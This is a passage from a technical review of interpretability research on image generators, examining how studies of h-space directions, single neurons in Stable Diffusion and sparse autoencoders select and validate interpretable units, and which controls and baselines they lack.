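The main comparison covers photographs of people (the FFHQ dataset), animal faces (AFHQ-v2) and cars (Stanford Cars). The ten other methods are two variational autoencoders (an older kind of generator), three GAN methods and five diffusion methods, including Asyrp. Each cell gives the result for *GeoNaviDiff*, then the best result from the other ten.

| Measure | People | Animal faces | Cars |
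|---|---|---|---|
| FID (lower is better) | 26.8 / 52.6 | 13.7 / 20.9 | 18.9 / 24.6 |
| Perceptual path length (lower is smoother) | 42.4 / 94.3 | 68.6 / 89.0 | 71.4 / 93.6 |
| Change outside the target (lower is better) | 0.08 / 0.10 | 0.07 / 0.12 | 0.06 / 0.12 |
| Disentanglement (higher is better) | 0.76 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.57 | 0.69 / 0.62 |

It came first on every measure, and its FID for people is about half Asyrp's 53.9. But FID, path length and change outside the target can all improve when a method edits less. The table has no measure of how strongly each method changed the target attribute. To avoid this problem, Wu and colleagues matched the strength of the edits before comparing style channels with GANSpace.

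The high disentanglement score may reflect StyleGAN's channels more than h-space, because the controls were disentangled before they reached the diffusion model. Wu and colleagues had already measured a score of 0.75 for StyleSpace on faces, although with different attributes and classifiers. The main table lacks a comparison with the same channels edited in StyleGAN, which would show how much the transfer adds.

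### Whether h-space has controls of its own

The table in *GeoNaviDiff* includes only one earlier h-space editor, Asyrp, which needs a separately trained network for every attribute. It omits Haas and colleagues' method and also Park and colleagues', although the paper cites the latter's search for directions. These two methods most directly challenge the paper's premise that h-space has no reusable controls, so the table makes that premise look stronger than it is.

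The diffusion bottleneck has reusable controls for faces, meaning fixed directions that make the same change to many images. Haas and colleagues' principal components and labelled directions work across faces, and Kwon and colleagues could replace smile shifts computed for each image with their average. It is less clear that such controls exist for more varied images. PCA directions were less interpretable for churches and bedrooms, and Park and colleagues' directions transferred poorly between images late in denoising.

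There is no evidence on whether a single bottleneck channel can act as a control, as a style channel does in StyleGAN. PCA, the Jacobian methods and the learned shifts all mix the bottleneck's channels, so they couldn't have found a channel that controls one thing by itself. The Navigator doesn't test this either. It computes a different movement for each image and timestep, so its success shows that h-space can carry out StyleGAN's edits, but not whether any of the 512 bottleneck channels has a clear meaning.

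## Single neurons and sparse features in diffusion models, 2023–2026

Two studies picked out individual neurons in the attention layers through which the prompt enters Stable Diffusion's U-Net, rather than in the bottleneck. They use "neuron" in different senses, and switching off the chosen neurons has opposite effects in the two studies.

Stable Diffusion turns a prompt into a list of vectors, one per token (a word or part of a word). A cross-attention layer computes a key and a value from each token's vector, and a query from each position in the image. The better a position's query matches a token's key, the more weight that token's value gets in the layer's output at that position. If "cat" has a weight of 0.9 at some position, the output there is mostly the value for "cat".

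### Weights that hold back a subject

In *Cones*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2023) use "neuron" to mean a single weight. The attention layer multiplies its input by these weights to get keys and values, and a single output depends on hundreds of them.

Liu and colleagues wanted Stable Diffusion 1.4 to draw a particular subject, such as somebody's cat, given a few photographs of it. The usual approach is to retrain the model until a made-up word in the prompt produces that cat. They instead looked for weights they could set to zero to get the same result.

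Their loss, L, measures how badly the model reproduces the photographs when the prompt contains the made-up word, plus how much it forgets about other cats. If a weight θ shrinks slightly to αθ, the loss changes by:

$$L(\alpha\theta)-L(\theta)\approx-(1-\alpha)\,\theta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta}$$

Shrinking a weight lowers the loss when the weight times its gradient is positive. For example, if the weight is 0.5 and the gradient is 0.2, the product is 0.1, and shrinking the weight by 1% lowers the loss by about 0.001. If the weight is −0.5 and the gradient is the same, shrinking the weight by 1% raises the loss by about 0.001. The method repeats this calculation as the weights shrink, adds up the products for each weight, and selects the weights whose total exceeds a threshold.

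On average, this rule selected 1.32% of the attention weights for a single subject. But under the paper's theorem, any weight with a positive product is a concept neuron. If positive and negative products are about equally common, about half of all weights would qualify for any subject. The low percentage comes from the threshold, so it doesn't show that the model stores a subject such as a cat in only a few weights.

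After the researchers set the selected weights to zero, without changing any others, the model drew the subject. Its images had a CLIP similarity of 0.725 to the photographs, compared with 0.731 for DreamBooth, which retrains the whole model. They matched their prompts slightly better than DreamBooth's (0.361 against 0.344).

The result reveals little about what the weights represent, however. Zeroing the "cat neurons" makes the cat appear, whereas ablating a GAN's tree units removed trees, so it seems more natural to describe the cat neurons as weights that keep the model from drawing this cat. Liu and colleagues also chose these weights by how much shrinking them would help the model reproduce the photographs, so the result mainly confirms that the selection rule works. The main comparison has no control that zeroes random weights, although doing so would be unlikely to produce a particular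 cat.

The paper presents the small overlap between subjects as evidence that the neurons are disentangled. In one layer, a cat and a wooden pot shared only 2.42% of their combined concept neurons. But two random selections of 1.32% of the weights would share even less, about 0.7% of their combined weights. The rule may select more than 1.32% in that layer, which would raise the overlap expected by chance, so the figure alone can't show whether the overlap is unusually small or large.

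### Neurons that trigger memorized images

Some prompts make Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a training image almost exactly, whatever the starting noise. In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) searched for the neurons responsible, defining a neuron as one output of the value calculation in a cross-attention layer.

This neuron is closer to a GAN unit, but it has no feature map to compare with the outline of an object in the image. Its layer computes values from the prompt alone, so the neuron has one activation per token, and that activation is the same at every timestep and for every starting noise.

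To detect memorization quickly, the researchers run only the first denoising step from several starting noises and subtract each starting noise from the network's noise prediction. The resulting differences are much more similar to one another for memorized prompts than for others. The researchers count a prompt as memorized if the highest similarity between any two differences is above 0.428, a cut-off they set using 50,000 ordinary prompts.

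The search for one memorized prompt goes like this:

1. Record each neuron's average activation and standard deviation on ordinary prompts.
2. Switch off every neuron whose activation on the memorized prompt is more than 5 standard deviations from its average.
3. If the prompt still counts as memorized, lower the limit by 0.25 standard deviations, add the most active neurons of each layer, and try again.
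4. Switch the selected neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then singly, and drop those that don't bring the memorization back.

The search ended with a median of 4 neurons for prompts that reproduce a whole image. The table shows the effect of switching them off, with similarity measured by a network that detects copied images.

| Change | Similarity to the training image | Similarity between images from different noise |
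|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Random neurons off, same number and layers | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| Selected neurons off | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| All neurons on, four random tokens added to the prompt | 0.09 | 0.15 |

The random control shows that switching off a few arbitrary neurons does not break the copying. Hintersdorf and colleagues also measured the result with starting noise they had not used in the search. Most random neurons will have ordinary activations on the prompt, though, so neurons with unusual activations would be a stricter control. Step 4 partly provides this control, because without it the median was 26.5 neurons, and the researchers could switch most of them back on without restoring the copy.

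The last row shows that the copying is fragile, since adding four random tokens to the prompt stopped it as effectively as deactivating the selected neurons. Reproducing the image seems to depend on a precise signal from the prompt, and deactivating the neurons is one way to disrupt that signal. Hintersdorf and colleagues say that these neurons trigger the copying, while other parts of the U-Net carry it out.

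They describe 28 of the prompts as memorized by a single neuron, but step 4 tends to give small counts. Suppose switching off either neuron A or neuron B is enough to stop the copying. When the procedure switches A back on, there is still no copying because B is off, so it drops A and reports only B. "A single neuron" therefore means that switching off that neuron is enough to stop the copying, though switching off a different one might also work.

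Some neurons affect many prompts. Two of them account for 17% of the prompts that reproduce whole images, one linked to pictures of people and the other to podcast covers. They look more like neurons for a type of prompt than neurons that store individual images.

The evidence is weaker for prompts that reproduce only an image's general layout. For these prompts, the intervention needed a median of 21 neurons, and the generated images' similarity to the training image was 0.04 before it and 0.05 after. The measure evidently can't detect this kind of copying, so it can't show that the copying stopped. The intervention did change the images almost completely, while intervening on random neurons did not.

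### How a sparse autoencoder works

Selecting single neurons works best if each responds to only one concept. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) say that one reason to use sparse autoencoders is that individual neurons often respond to unrelated concepts. One explanation is that networks have more concepts to represent than a layer has units, so they represent them along overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those directions.

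It is a small network that receives a list of activations, x, and tries to reproduce it. The simplest version has two steps:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number for each sparse feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction, a column of W_dec, by that number and adds up the results. Training minimizes:

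$$L=\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in z, which encourages the network to use few features at once. Another version, TopK, has no such penalty and keeps only the k largest numbers in z.

In a small example, a layer has two units and a dictionary of three features: a tree along (0.6, 0.8), a building along (0.8, −0.6) and a car along (−1, 0). For simplicity, the encoder uses the same directions without biases. If the activations are (1.28, 1.54), the encoder computes 2 for the tree, 0.1 for the building and −1.28 for the car, and ReLU sets the negative value to 0. With k = 1, TopK keeps only the tree. The decoder returns 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6), and the squared error is 0.08² + 0.06² = 0.01.

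The penalty can have the same effect. With λ = 0.2, using the building removes the error of 0.01 but adds a penalty of 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, so leaving the building out gives a lower total.

The dictionary holds three features although the layer has only two units, which works only if few features are present together. If a tree with strength 2 and a car with strength 1 occur at the same place, the activations are (0.2, 1.6). The encoder then gets 1.4 for the tree and −0.2 for the car, so it underestimates the tree and misses the car. In a layer with hundreds of units, many directions can be nearly at right angles to each other, which reduces this interference.

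The training loss rewards only accurate reconstruction with few features, so someone still has to find out what each feature represents, and it may be nothing a person would recognize.

### From SDXL Turbo to later models

In 2024, Surkov and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to SDXL Turbo, a relative of Stable Diffusion that can generate an image in one step. When it does, researchers don't need to consider how a feature changes between timesteps.

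Shabalin, Kharlapenko and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Large Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Dictionary Learning*, report that Surkov's group trained autoencoders on several hidden layers of the U-Net. The group tested *steering*, adding a feature's direction to the activations during generation, and also generated pictures guided by features alone. *CASL* objects that the features had no labels, so people had to interpret them afterwards.

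Later studies differ in where and when they collect activations. Shabalin and colleagues used a transformer, *CASL* used the bottleneck of U-Nets that work directly on pixels, and *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (Yeung, Poduval and colleagues, 2026) used the middle of Stable Diffusion's U-Net.

| Study | Layer | Timesteps | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
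| Shabalin and colleagues | Block 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell | The first only | 64,000, with 64 active per patch |
| *CASL* | U-Net bottleneck | 50, from 999 to 500 | 65,536, with no fixed number active |
| Yeung and colleagues | Cross-attention layer at the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 6, from 981 to 1 | 3,840, with an average of 50 active per position over all six timesteps |

(For *CASL*, the supplement gives a different set-up, with a single fixed timestep and 32 features per channel instead of 128, or 16,384 in total.)

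Researchers set a dictionary's size before training, so a larger dictionary doesn't necessarily mean that the network represents more things. The dictionary in the last row has 3,840 features, half as many as the 7,680 numbers in its input (1,280 activations per position at each of six timesteps).

### What replaces the bottleneck in a transformer

A transformer divides the compressed image into patches and represents each patch by a vector that stays the same length from the first block to the last, so it has no bottleneck. Each block adds an update to these vectors. Researchers call the running total the *residual stream* and usually study it instead of a bottleneck.

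Unlike a U-Net, FLUX.1 has no skip connections that let image information bypass the middle of the network. But later blocks still receive the prompt and the timestep, so the image patches in one block don't determine the picture by themselves.

When a model has no bottleneck, researchers have to choose which depth to study. Shabalin and colleagues mainly used block 18 of FLUX.1 Schnell, a fast version of a 12-billion-parameter model, because it lies about halfway through the model's parameters. They also trained autoencoders at other depths.

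At first, more than 99% of their features rarely or never activated. Fewer than 1,000 remained in use, yet the autoencoder still explained over 60% of the variance in the activations. Most of that variance lies along a few dozen principal components, and the features had concentrated on them.

To fix this, the researchers rescaled the principal components to equal variance before training. If one component has a variance of 99 and another has a variance of 1, a dictionary that reproduces only the first explains 99% of the variance before rescaling but 50% after it. With this change, fewer than 30% of the features were inactive.

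The dictionary therefore depends both on what the network represents and on how researchers scale the activations. Without rescaling, a sparse autoencoder can miss attributes that vary little, much as SeFa had no separate direction for eyeglasses.

### Letting a model write the labels

Labelling 64,000 features by hand would take too long, so Shabalin and colleagues used Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model that handles both images and text. For each feature, they gave the model the images that activated the feature most strongly, with the active patches painted blue, and it described what the images had in common. The model then classified images one at a time as matching the description or not, and its accuracy is the feature's score.

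This method has no fixed list of concepts, unlike the segmentation model in *GAN Dissection*, but it relies on top-activating images, which can mislead. The researchers scored only features that became active, and warn that the descriptions might pick up something simple, such as colour.

Neurons from the small fully connected networks inside the transformer's blocks generally scored lower than the sparse features, but several scored extremely high and responded to connected regions with a consistent meaning. Some single neurons in this model are therefore interpretable.

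A second kind of dictionary scored about as well as the sparse autoencoder. It collects actual activation vectors that its existing entries reconstruct poorly, rather than learning directions. When the researchers looked at examples, its entries mostly represented colours, textures and regions, while the autoencoder's more often represented objects such as hats and faces. The score doesn't distinguish between reliable labels for colours and reliable labels for objects.

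Steering added a feature's direction to a chosen part of the image during the first 5 of 7 steps. Steering at every step caused visible artifacts. The effect often matched the images that activated the feature, but only if the prompt was already related to it. For example, an anime feature changed the style of "A cartoon" but had no effect on "A person". Subtracting a direction removed only small details. These observations come from example images, without a success rate over the whole dictionary.

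### Features of the prompt

In *SAEdit*, Kamenetsky, Dorfman and colleagues (2025) trained their autoencoder on the output of T5, the network that turns a prompt into vectors for FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5. They did not use the transformer's image activations.

To find a control for laughing, they encode "a woman" and "a woman laughing" and record each feature's highest activation across the tokens of each prompt. They divide the value for "a woman laughing" by the value for "a woman" and keep the features with the highest ratios. Adding these features to one token, such as "woman", makes that person laugh and leaves other people in the scene mostly unchanged. A multiplier sets the strength of the edit, which increases during denoising so that it doesn't disturb the layout.

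The ratio can rank a barely active feature above a much more active one. The formula adds a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If this constant is 0.001, a feature that rises from 0.1 to 1.2 has a ratio of about 12, while one that rises from 0 to 0.05 has a ratio of 50. Kamenetsky and colleagues combine many pairs of prompts, which should reduce the influence of such cases.

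The same directions work in both image models because both receive T5's output. This makes the method practical, but it also means the sparse features describe the text encoder and could exist even if neither image model had a separate internal representation of laughing. Shabalin and colleagues make a similar point about another study that placed its autoencoders in the text encoder.

### Matching bottleneck features to named concepts

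*CASL* matches sparse features to concepts chosen in advance, to avoid labelling the features afterwards. After training an autoencoder on the bottleneck, it uses 1,000 real images to train a linear map for each concept, such as smiling. The map turns the sparse features into a bottleneck shift, and is trained to add a smile using the same kind of CLIP loss as in Asyrp. *CASL* then takes the features with the largest weights in this map as the features for smiling.

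To test a concept, *CASL* uses only the feature with the largest weights. The shift is:

$$\Delta h=\alpha\,z_i\,w_i$$

Here z_i is the feature's activation at a position, w_i is the vector that the linear map learned for it, and α sets the strength. The feature controls where and how strongly the edit acts, but the edit's direction comes from w_i, which CLIP training optimized to produce a smile, and not from the feature's own direction in the autoencoder's dictionary. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that this feature represents smiling within the model.

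The main measure divides the average change in the classifier's score for the target attribute by the average change in its scores for the other attributes. If the smile score changes by 2 and the others by 0.5 on average, the ratio is 4. The table gives the average and spread over 32 faces.

| Attribute | *CASL* | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling | 4.47 ± 2.32 | 3.36 ± 2.06 |
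| Big nose | 1.06 ± 0.61 | 1.04 ± 0.78 |
| Young | 1.82 ± 1.12 | 1.69 ± 1.22 |
| Beard | 2.16 ± 1.08 | 2.06 ± 1.54 |
| Blond hair | 1.39 ± 1.21 | 1.30 ± 1.01 |

The method's lead is substantial for smiling. For the other attributes it is tiny compared with the spread, so 32 images can't establish that the method is better. The comparison also lacks the two controls that matter most for interpretability, which are training the same map on a random sparse feature and training it on just one of the bottleneck's 512 original channels.

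A separate test used the selected features to classify real faces. The top feature alone identified smiling with 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing, and the top 16 reached 99%. For "big nose" and "young", the top 16 reached only 82% and 86%, although the paper's text says that all the classifiers exceeded 93%. Most of the information about a smile is therefore spread over several features, even in a dictionary trained to use few of them.

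However, using more features made the edits less precise, especially strong edits. The best number of features for detecting an attribute isn't necessarily the best number for changing it.

### When a feature enters the image

A diffusion model's activations change gradually, so much of what an autoencoder learns at one timestep is predictable from the previous one. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, Yeung and colleagues found that a linear prediction explained 67% of the variance at later timesteps, even with only six timesteps spread over the run.

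They therefore removed the predictable part before training. Suppose something enters with a strength of 10 and each prediction is 0.9 times the previous activation. If nothing new happens, the activations are 10, 9 and 8.1. Subtracting the predictions leaves 10, 0 and 0, which shows when it entered. If the second activation were 12, subtracting the prediction would leave 3.

The input to the autoencoder is the first activation at one position, followed by the remainders from the later timesteps. Each feature therefore covers the whole run and changes over time in its own way. One alternative is to train a separate dictionary at every timestep, but then features have to be matched between dictionaries. Another is to use one dictionary for all timesteps.

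By the study's measure, 64% of the method's features had at least three fifths of their effect in a single transition between timesteps, compared with 4% for an autoencoder trained on the raw activations. But this measure uses the same linear predictions as the training. When the researchers measured plain differences between timesteps instead, the gap narrowed to 59% versus 37%.

In a more direct test, the prompt was switched partway through generation, for example from a cat to a tiger. A classifier then used the change in the sparse features to predict at which of four times the switch had happened. Its accuracy was 45% with the new method and 31% with the autoencoder trained on raw activations, compared with 25% for guessing. Using a separate dictionary for each timestep raised accuracy to 63%, because each feature in those dictionaries belongs to a known time.

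The researchers also inferred the time without a classifier, from the five features that changed most, and were right in 60% of cases, the figure given in the main text. The analysis they had specified in advance instead used the five features most informative to the classifier, and it was right in only 36% of cases. Both results are above chance.

The choice of examples was selective too. The paper shows an early, a middle and a late feature. According to the paper, a fixed rule chose them. The rule ranked features by how strongly and how rarely they were active and kept eight in each group. The late example responds to necklaces on display busts, and it was the only one of its eight whose top six images all showed the same kind of object. A reader who saw only this example would overestimate how easy late features are to name.

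Yeung and colleagues steered an image towards a new prompt, such as "tiger", by adding the difference between its sparse features and those of an image for the new prompt. They compared methods at the same amount of visible change, measured with LPIPS, and used CLIP to measure how much closer the image came to the new prompt.

| Source of the edit | Gain at LPIPS 0.15 | Gain at LPIPS 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
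| Dictionary of remainders over time | 0.184 | 0.337 |
| Dictionary of raw activations over time | 0.146 | 0.330 |
| Dictionary from the first timestep, reused at all six | 0.135 | 0.251 |
| No dictionary | 0.139 | 0.319 |

The reused dictionary follows Surkov and colleagues' approach. The method in the last row adds the difference between the average activations of the two images' edited regions. Each figure has a 95% interval extending more than 0.1 in either direction, and most differences between methods are too small to interpret. Sparse features therefore gave no clear advantage for steering in this test. The test also changed many features at once, so it couldn't show whether any single feature has the effect its label suggests.

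Yeung and colleagues then applied the method to DiT-XL/2, a transformer that generates images from a class label. They used the update from the 14th of its 28 blocks at five timesteps, with 2,880 features. When they switched the class at one of three times during generation, they could identify the time from five features in 62% of cases, compared with 54% for a single dictionary that receives the timestep as an extra input.

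The overall size of the change in the sparse features predicted the time better than either set of five features did, with 85% accuracy for the new method and 90% for the other dictionary. After the researchers removed the effect of size, the two sets performed about equally well.

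## How the choice of units and directions affects claims of interpretability

The papers' reference lists only partly support the view that the work on GANs and diffusion models is one line of research in which each group adopted the previous group's methods. If it were, later studies might also have adopted the earlier controls, such as the rotation test on AlexNet or the removal of 20 random units from a GAN.

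### What the diffusion papers cite

None of the five diffusion papers in the table cites *GAN Dissection*, and only two cite GANSpace.

| Paper | Cites *GAN Dissection* | Cites GANSpace | What it takes from GAN research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kwon and colleagues | No | Yes | The goal of a latent space for editing |
| Haas and colleagues | No | Yes | PCA, vector arithmetic and a way to separate attributes |
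| Olson and colleagues | No | No | Nothing direct |
| Shabalin and colleagues | No | No | A passing mention of steering in GANs |
| *CASL* | No | No | Two datasets of faces |

The second row shows the clearest influence of earlier work. Haas and colleagues write that GAN research had shown principal components to be interpretable editing directions, cite GANSpace for this, and set out to show the same in h-space. They credit InterFaceGAN for the idea of removing one attribute's direction from another's. For adding and subtracting latent vectors, they cite a 2016 GAN paper by Radford and colleagues, which Bau and colleagues also cite as earlier work. *GAN Dissection* and h-space editing therefore share a source, but this doesn't show that one was derived from the other.

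The link to GAN work is weaker for Kwon and colleagues. Their paper mentions GANSpace once, in an appendix list of nine works on GAN editing. They compare h-space with GAN latent spaces in general, but cite no GAN study for their choice of the bottleneck.

The three papers on sparse autoencoders instead trace their method to language models, and all three cite *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023). Shabalin and colleagues' automatic labelling closely resembles the human study in *GAN Dissection*, but they adapted it from work in which one language model explains the neurons of another.

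A paper may have been influenced by work it doesn't cite. David Bau and Antonio Torralba, who worked on *GAN Dissection*, later worked on Concept Sliders, an editing method for diffusion models that both Shabalin and colleagues and *CASL* cite. Other links are explicit, such as the h-space search that adapted Voynov and Babenko's reconstructor. The link to earlier GAN work is therefore documented for some ways of finding directions, but not for the labelling of units.

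### The selection rules side by side

The table shows how each study chose what to report. "Share kept" is the fraction of candidates that passed the selection rule or that raters found interpretable. The last column shows whether the researchers tested their choice on images or starting noise they had not used to make it.

| Study | Candidates | Selection rule | Share kept | Who named them | Control | Fresh images |
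|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bau and colleagues, *GAN Dissection* labels | 512 units in a layer | Best IoU with any concept, if above 0.05 | Varies by layer | Segmentation model | None for labels | For thresholds only |
| Härkönen and colleagues | 512 components, 171 layer ranges | Variance, then by eye | No figure | Researchers | Random directions | Examples only |
| Voynov and Babenko | Trained directions | Easy for a network to tell apart | 26% to 69% | Eleven raters | Random directions, axes of z | Several images per direction |
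| Wu and colleagues | 6,048 style channels | Consistent location | 31% | Segmentation model, then researchers | Other methods' directions, for editing | Not clear |
| Kwon and colleagues | Any shift of the bottleneck | CLIP match with a prompt | 33 prompt pairs, no failure rate | The prompt | Random shifts | Yes |
| Haas and colleagues, PCA | Components at each timestep | Variance, then by eye | No figure | Researchers | Random directions | Examples only |
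| *Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* | 256 directions for celebrity faces | Easy for a network to tell apart | 28% | Two raters per direction | None | Eight images per direction |
| Hintersdorf and colleagues | Outputs of attention layers | Unusual activation, then a test by switching off | Median of 4 per prompt | No names needed | Random neurons | New starting noise |
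| Olson and colleagues, Stable Diffusion | Sparse features of the text encoder | Active on descriptive words | About 10% | Vision-language model | None for steering | Yes |
| Shabalin and colleagues | 64,000 sparse features | Active at all | No figure for interpretable features | Vision-language model | Single neurons | Not clear |
| *CASL* | 65,536 sparse features | Largest weights in a map trained with CLIP | 1 to 16 per concept | Researchers, in advance | Other editing methods | Yes |

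Most sets of directions that raters judged in full contained many failures. The studies in which researchers browsed components by eye give no comparable figure, so we can't tell from their example images whether their success rate was higher or they left out the failures.

The reported share of meaningful channels depends on how many top-ranked channels are counted. Wu and colleagues found 82% of their top 45 style channels meaningful, but 57% of their top 180, which implies that 66 of the next 135 (49%) were meaningful. All three figures are correct, but none estimates the share among all 6,048 channels, most of which were never eligible for the list.

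### How many matches chance could produce

The labelling rule in *GAN Dissection* compares every unit with every concept. The object classes, parts and materials make 390 concepts, so a layer of 512 units gives:

$$512\times390=199{,}680\ \text{pairs}$$

The half-object classes (the top of a sofa, for example) add another 1,344 concepts, bringing the total to 1,734 concepts and 887,808 unit-concept pairs. Only the best match for each unit is kept.

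Suppose that a unit represents nothing in particular, and that each concept has the same small chance, p, of passing the cut-offs with it by accident. If the comparisons are independent, the expected number of units with an accidental label is:

$$512\times\left(1-(1-p)^{390}\right)$$

| Chance of an accidental match per pair | Units labelled, 390 concepts | Units labelled, 1,734 concepts |
|---|---|---|
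| 1 in 100 | 502 | 512 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 165 | 422 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 82 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 | 9 |

The table shows that an error rate that sounds negligible for one pair can account for a large share of a layer's labels. Its figures aren't estimates of how many labels in *GAN Dissection* are wrong, because nobody knows p, and it surely differs between concepts. A unit is unlikely to match a rare object by accident but may easily match a wall. The comparisons also aren't independent, since a mask that overlaps sofas will often overlap the left halves of sofas too.

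Picking the best match also inflates its score. Suppose a unit's true IoU is 0.02 for all 390 concepts, and the measurements have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.01. The highest of 390 such errors is typically about three standard deviations, so the unit's best score would be around 0.05. The same pair would score about 0.02 on new images. Errors of this size can't explain strong matches such as the table unit's.

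### What a shuffled baseline would add

Testing on new images removes the inflation, but not every accidental match. The ceiling is nearly always at the top in pictures of living rooms, so a unit that is always active along the top edge, whatever the image contains, will overlap with ceilings in new images too.

A shuffled baseline would show how many units pass as interpretable even when their feature maps and the object masks come from different images. It pairs a unit's feature maps from one set of images with the object masks from another, so that the mask for image 1 is compared with the feature map for image 2. This preserves how much of the picture the unit and the object usually cover, and where, and breaks only the connection within each image. The baseline then repeats the whole procedure on these mismatched pairs, including the choice of threshold and the search for the best concept,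 and counts the units that pass.

If 200 units passed with the real pairs and 30 with the shuffled ones, position and chance alone could account for roughly 30 of the 200 labels. The comparison also lets one set a separate cut-off for each concept, which is better than a fixed 0.05 because an IoU of 0.10 might be unusually high for a lamp but ordinary for a ceiling.

Other claims need different baselines. To claim that units are better than arbitrary directions, researchers have to compare them with rotated axes, as they did for AlexNet. To claim that a unit is the best control for trees, they have to compare it with a combination of units fitted to trees. To claim that the concept is there because of training, they have to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, as language-model researchers have done with sparse autoencoders.

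### Selective units and important units

A unit can match a concept far better than chance and still contribute little to the network. In *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018), which Bau and colleagues cite, Morcos and colleagues tested units by removing them. They found, as mentioned earlier, that units selective for one class matter no more to a classifier's overall accuracy than other units do.

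This is a problem for any rule that selects units by how neatly they respond. Such a rule finds the units that are easiest to describe, and a reader may assume that they are also the most important. But the objection concerns classifiers, not image generators, and later tests on individual scene types showed that a few units can be vital for one class while hardly affecting overall accuracy. Selectivity is therefore a reasonable way to look for important units, as long as researchers then remove those units and measure the effect on individual classes.

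### Strongest examples and ordinary ones

The sofa unit that turned out to respond mostly to ceilings showed how misleading the top 20 images can be. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* tests for the same problem in text. The usual score measures how well an explanation predicts a feature's activation on a mix of its strongest examples and random ones. The researchers recalculated it on random text fragments alone.

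The scores fell significantly, so part of a good score comes from the strongest examples, which the explanations fit better than the whole range of activations. But the sparse features still beat the alternatives, especially in early layers, so the explanations were not an artefact of those examples. The researchers add that the test probably disadvantages sparse features, because few random fragments activate them.

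The same study found that single coordinates of the language model's residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions. This is the opposite of the result for AlexNet's units, so it isn't safe to assume that a network's axes are more interpretable than other directions. The language model result may not hold for image transformers. In FLUX.1, Shabalin and colleagues found that the few dimensions holding most of the variance line up with individual coordinates, which they call perplexing.

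### Sparse features from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders on networks that had learned nothing. They used Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In one version of each model, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers that had the same mean and variance. In another, they used the weights from before training. They trained sparse autoencoders on all the versions in the same way.

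The scores cover 100 features drawn at random from each autoencoder, which avoids hand-picking. A language model was given examples that activated a feature and generated an explanation of it. The model was then given passages with certain words marked, and used the explanation to classify whether the marked words were the ones that activated the feature. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect result scores 1.

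For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. In a further control, the trained model received fresh random noise in place of each word, so that even repeated words had different inputs, and the score was close to guessing. The measure can therefore distinguish structure from noise, but not structure the model learned from structure that was already in the text.

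A random network still processes the same word consistently, which probably explains much of this. A feature that responds only to the word "cat" is easy to explain even if the network has learned nothing about cats. Heap and colleagues checked this by using entropy to measure how widely each feature's activation was spread over different words. A feature active on one word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one equally active on four words has 2 bits.

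Entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained models, as one would expect if later features were more abstract, but it was generally lower in the random models and did not rise in this way. Training had therefore changed the features in a way that the standard score did not detect. The scores distinguished trained from random networks better in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in one-layer transformers.

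All of this evidence is about text, but the same concern applies to images. A patch of blue sky will produce similar activations wherever it appears, even in an untrained network, and a vision-language model will describe the resulting feature as "blue sky". Shabalin and colleagues cite Heap and colleagues for this reason and leave the question to future work. One could test this by running a randomly initialized denoiser on lightly noised photographs, training an autoencoder on its activations, and labelling the features in the same way. If they scored as well as those from FLUX.1, the score would be weak evidence of what FLUX.1 had learned.

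### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomized the autoencoder instead of the network. They began with artificial data built from known directions. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and summed about 20 of them to make each data point. Then they trained four kinds of autoencoder, each with 3,200 features, and counted how many of the true directions each one recovered.

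When every direction was equally common, three of the four reached an explained variance of about 0.67, which would normally pass for a reasonable reconstruction, but one of these three recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 99.9%. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four had an explained variance of about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

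An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong directions, and it tends to miss rare ones. This is somewhat less of a concern for Shabalin and colleagues' results because they used TopK, but even TopK missed more than half of the directions in the realistic case.

For the second test, Korznikov and colleagues used real activations from the language models Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. They compared ordinary autoencoders with three handicapped versions:

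- The frozen decoder keeps its features' directions at their random starting values, and training adjusts only the rest.
- The frozen encoder keeps the random weights that decide what activates each feature, apart from the threshold.
- The soft-frozen decoder lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to the random starting direction has to stay at 0.8 or above.

The main comparison gave these results:

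| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction (explained variance) | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Detecting known concepts from few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Changing a chosen fact by editing features | 0.72 | 0.73 |

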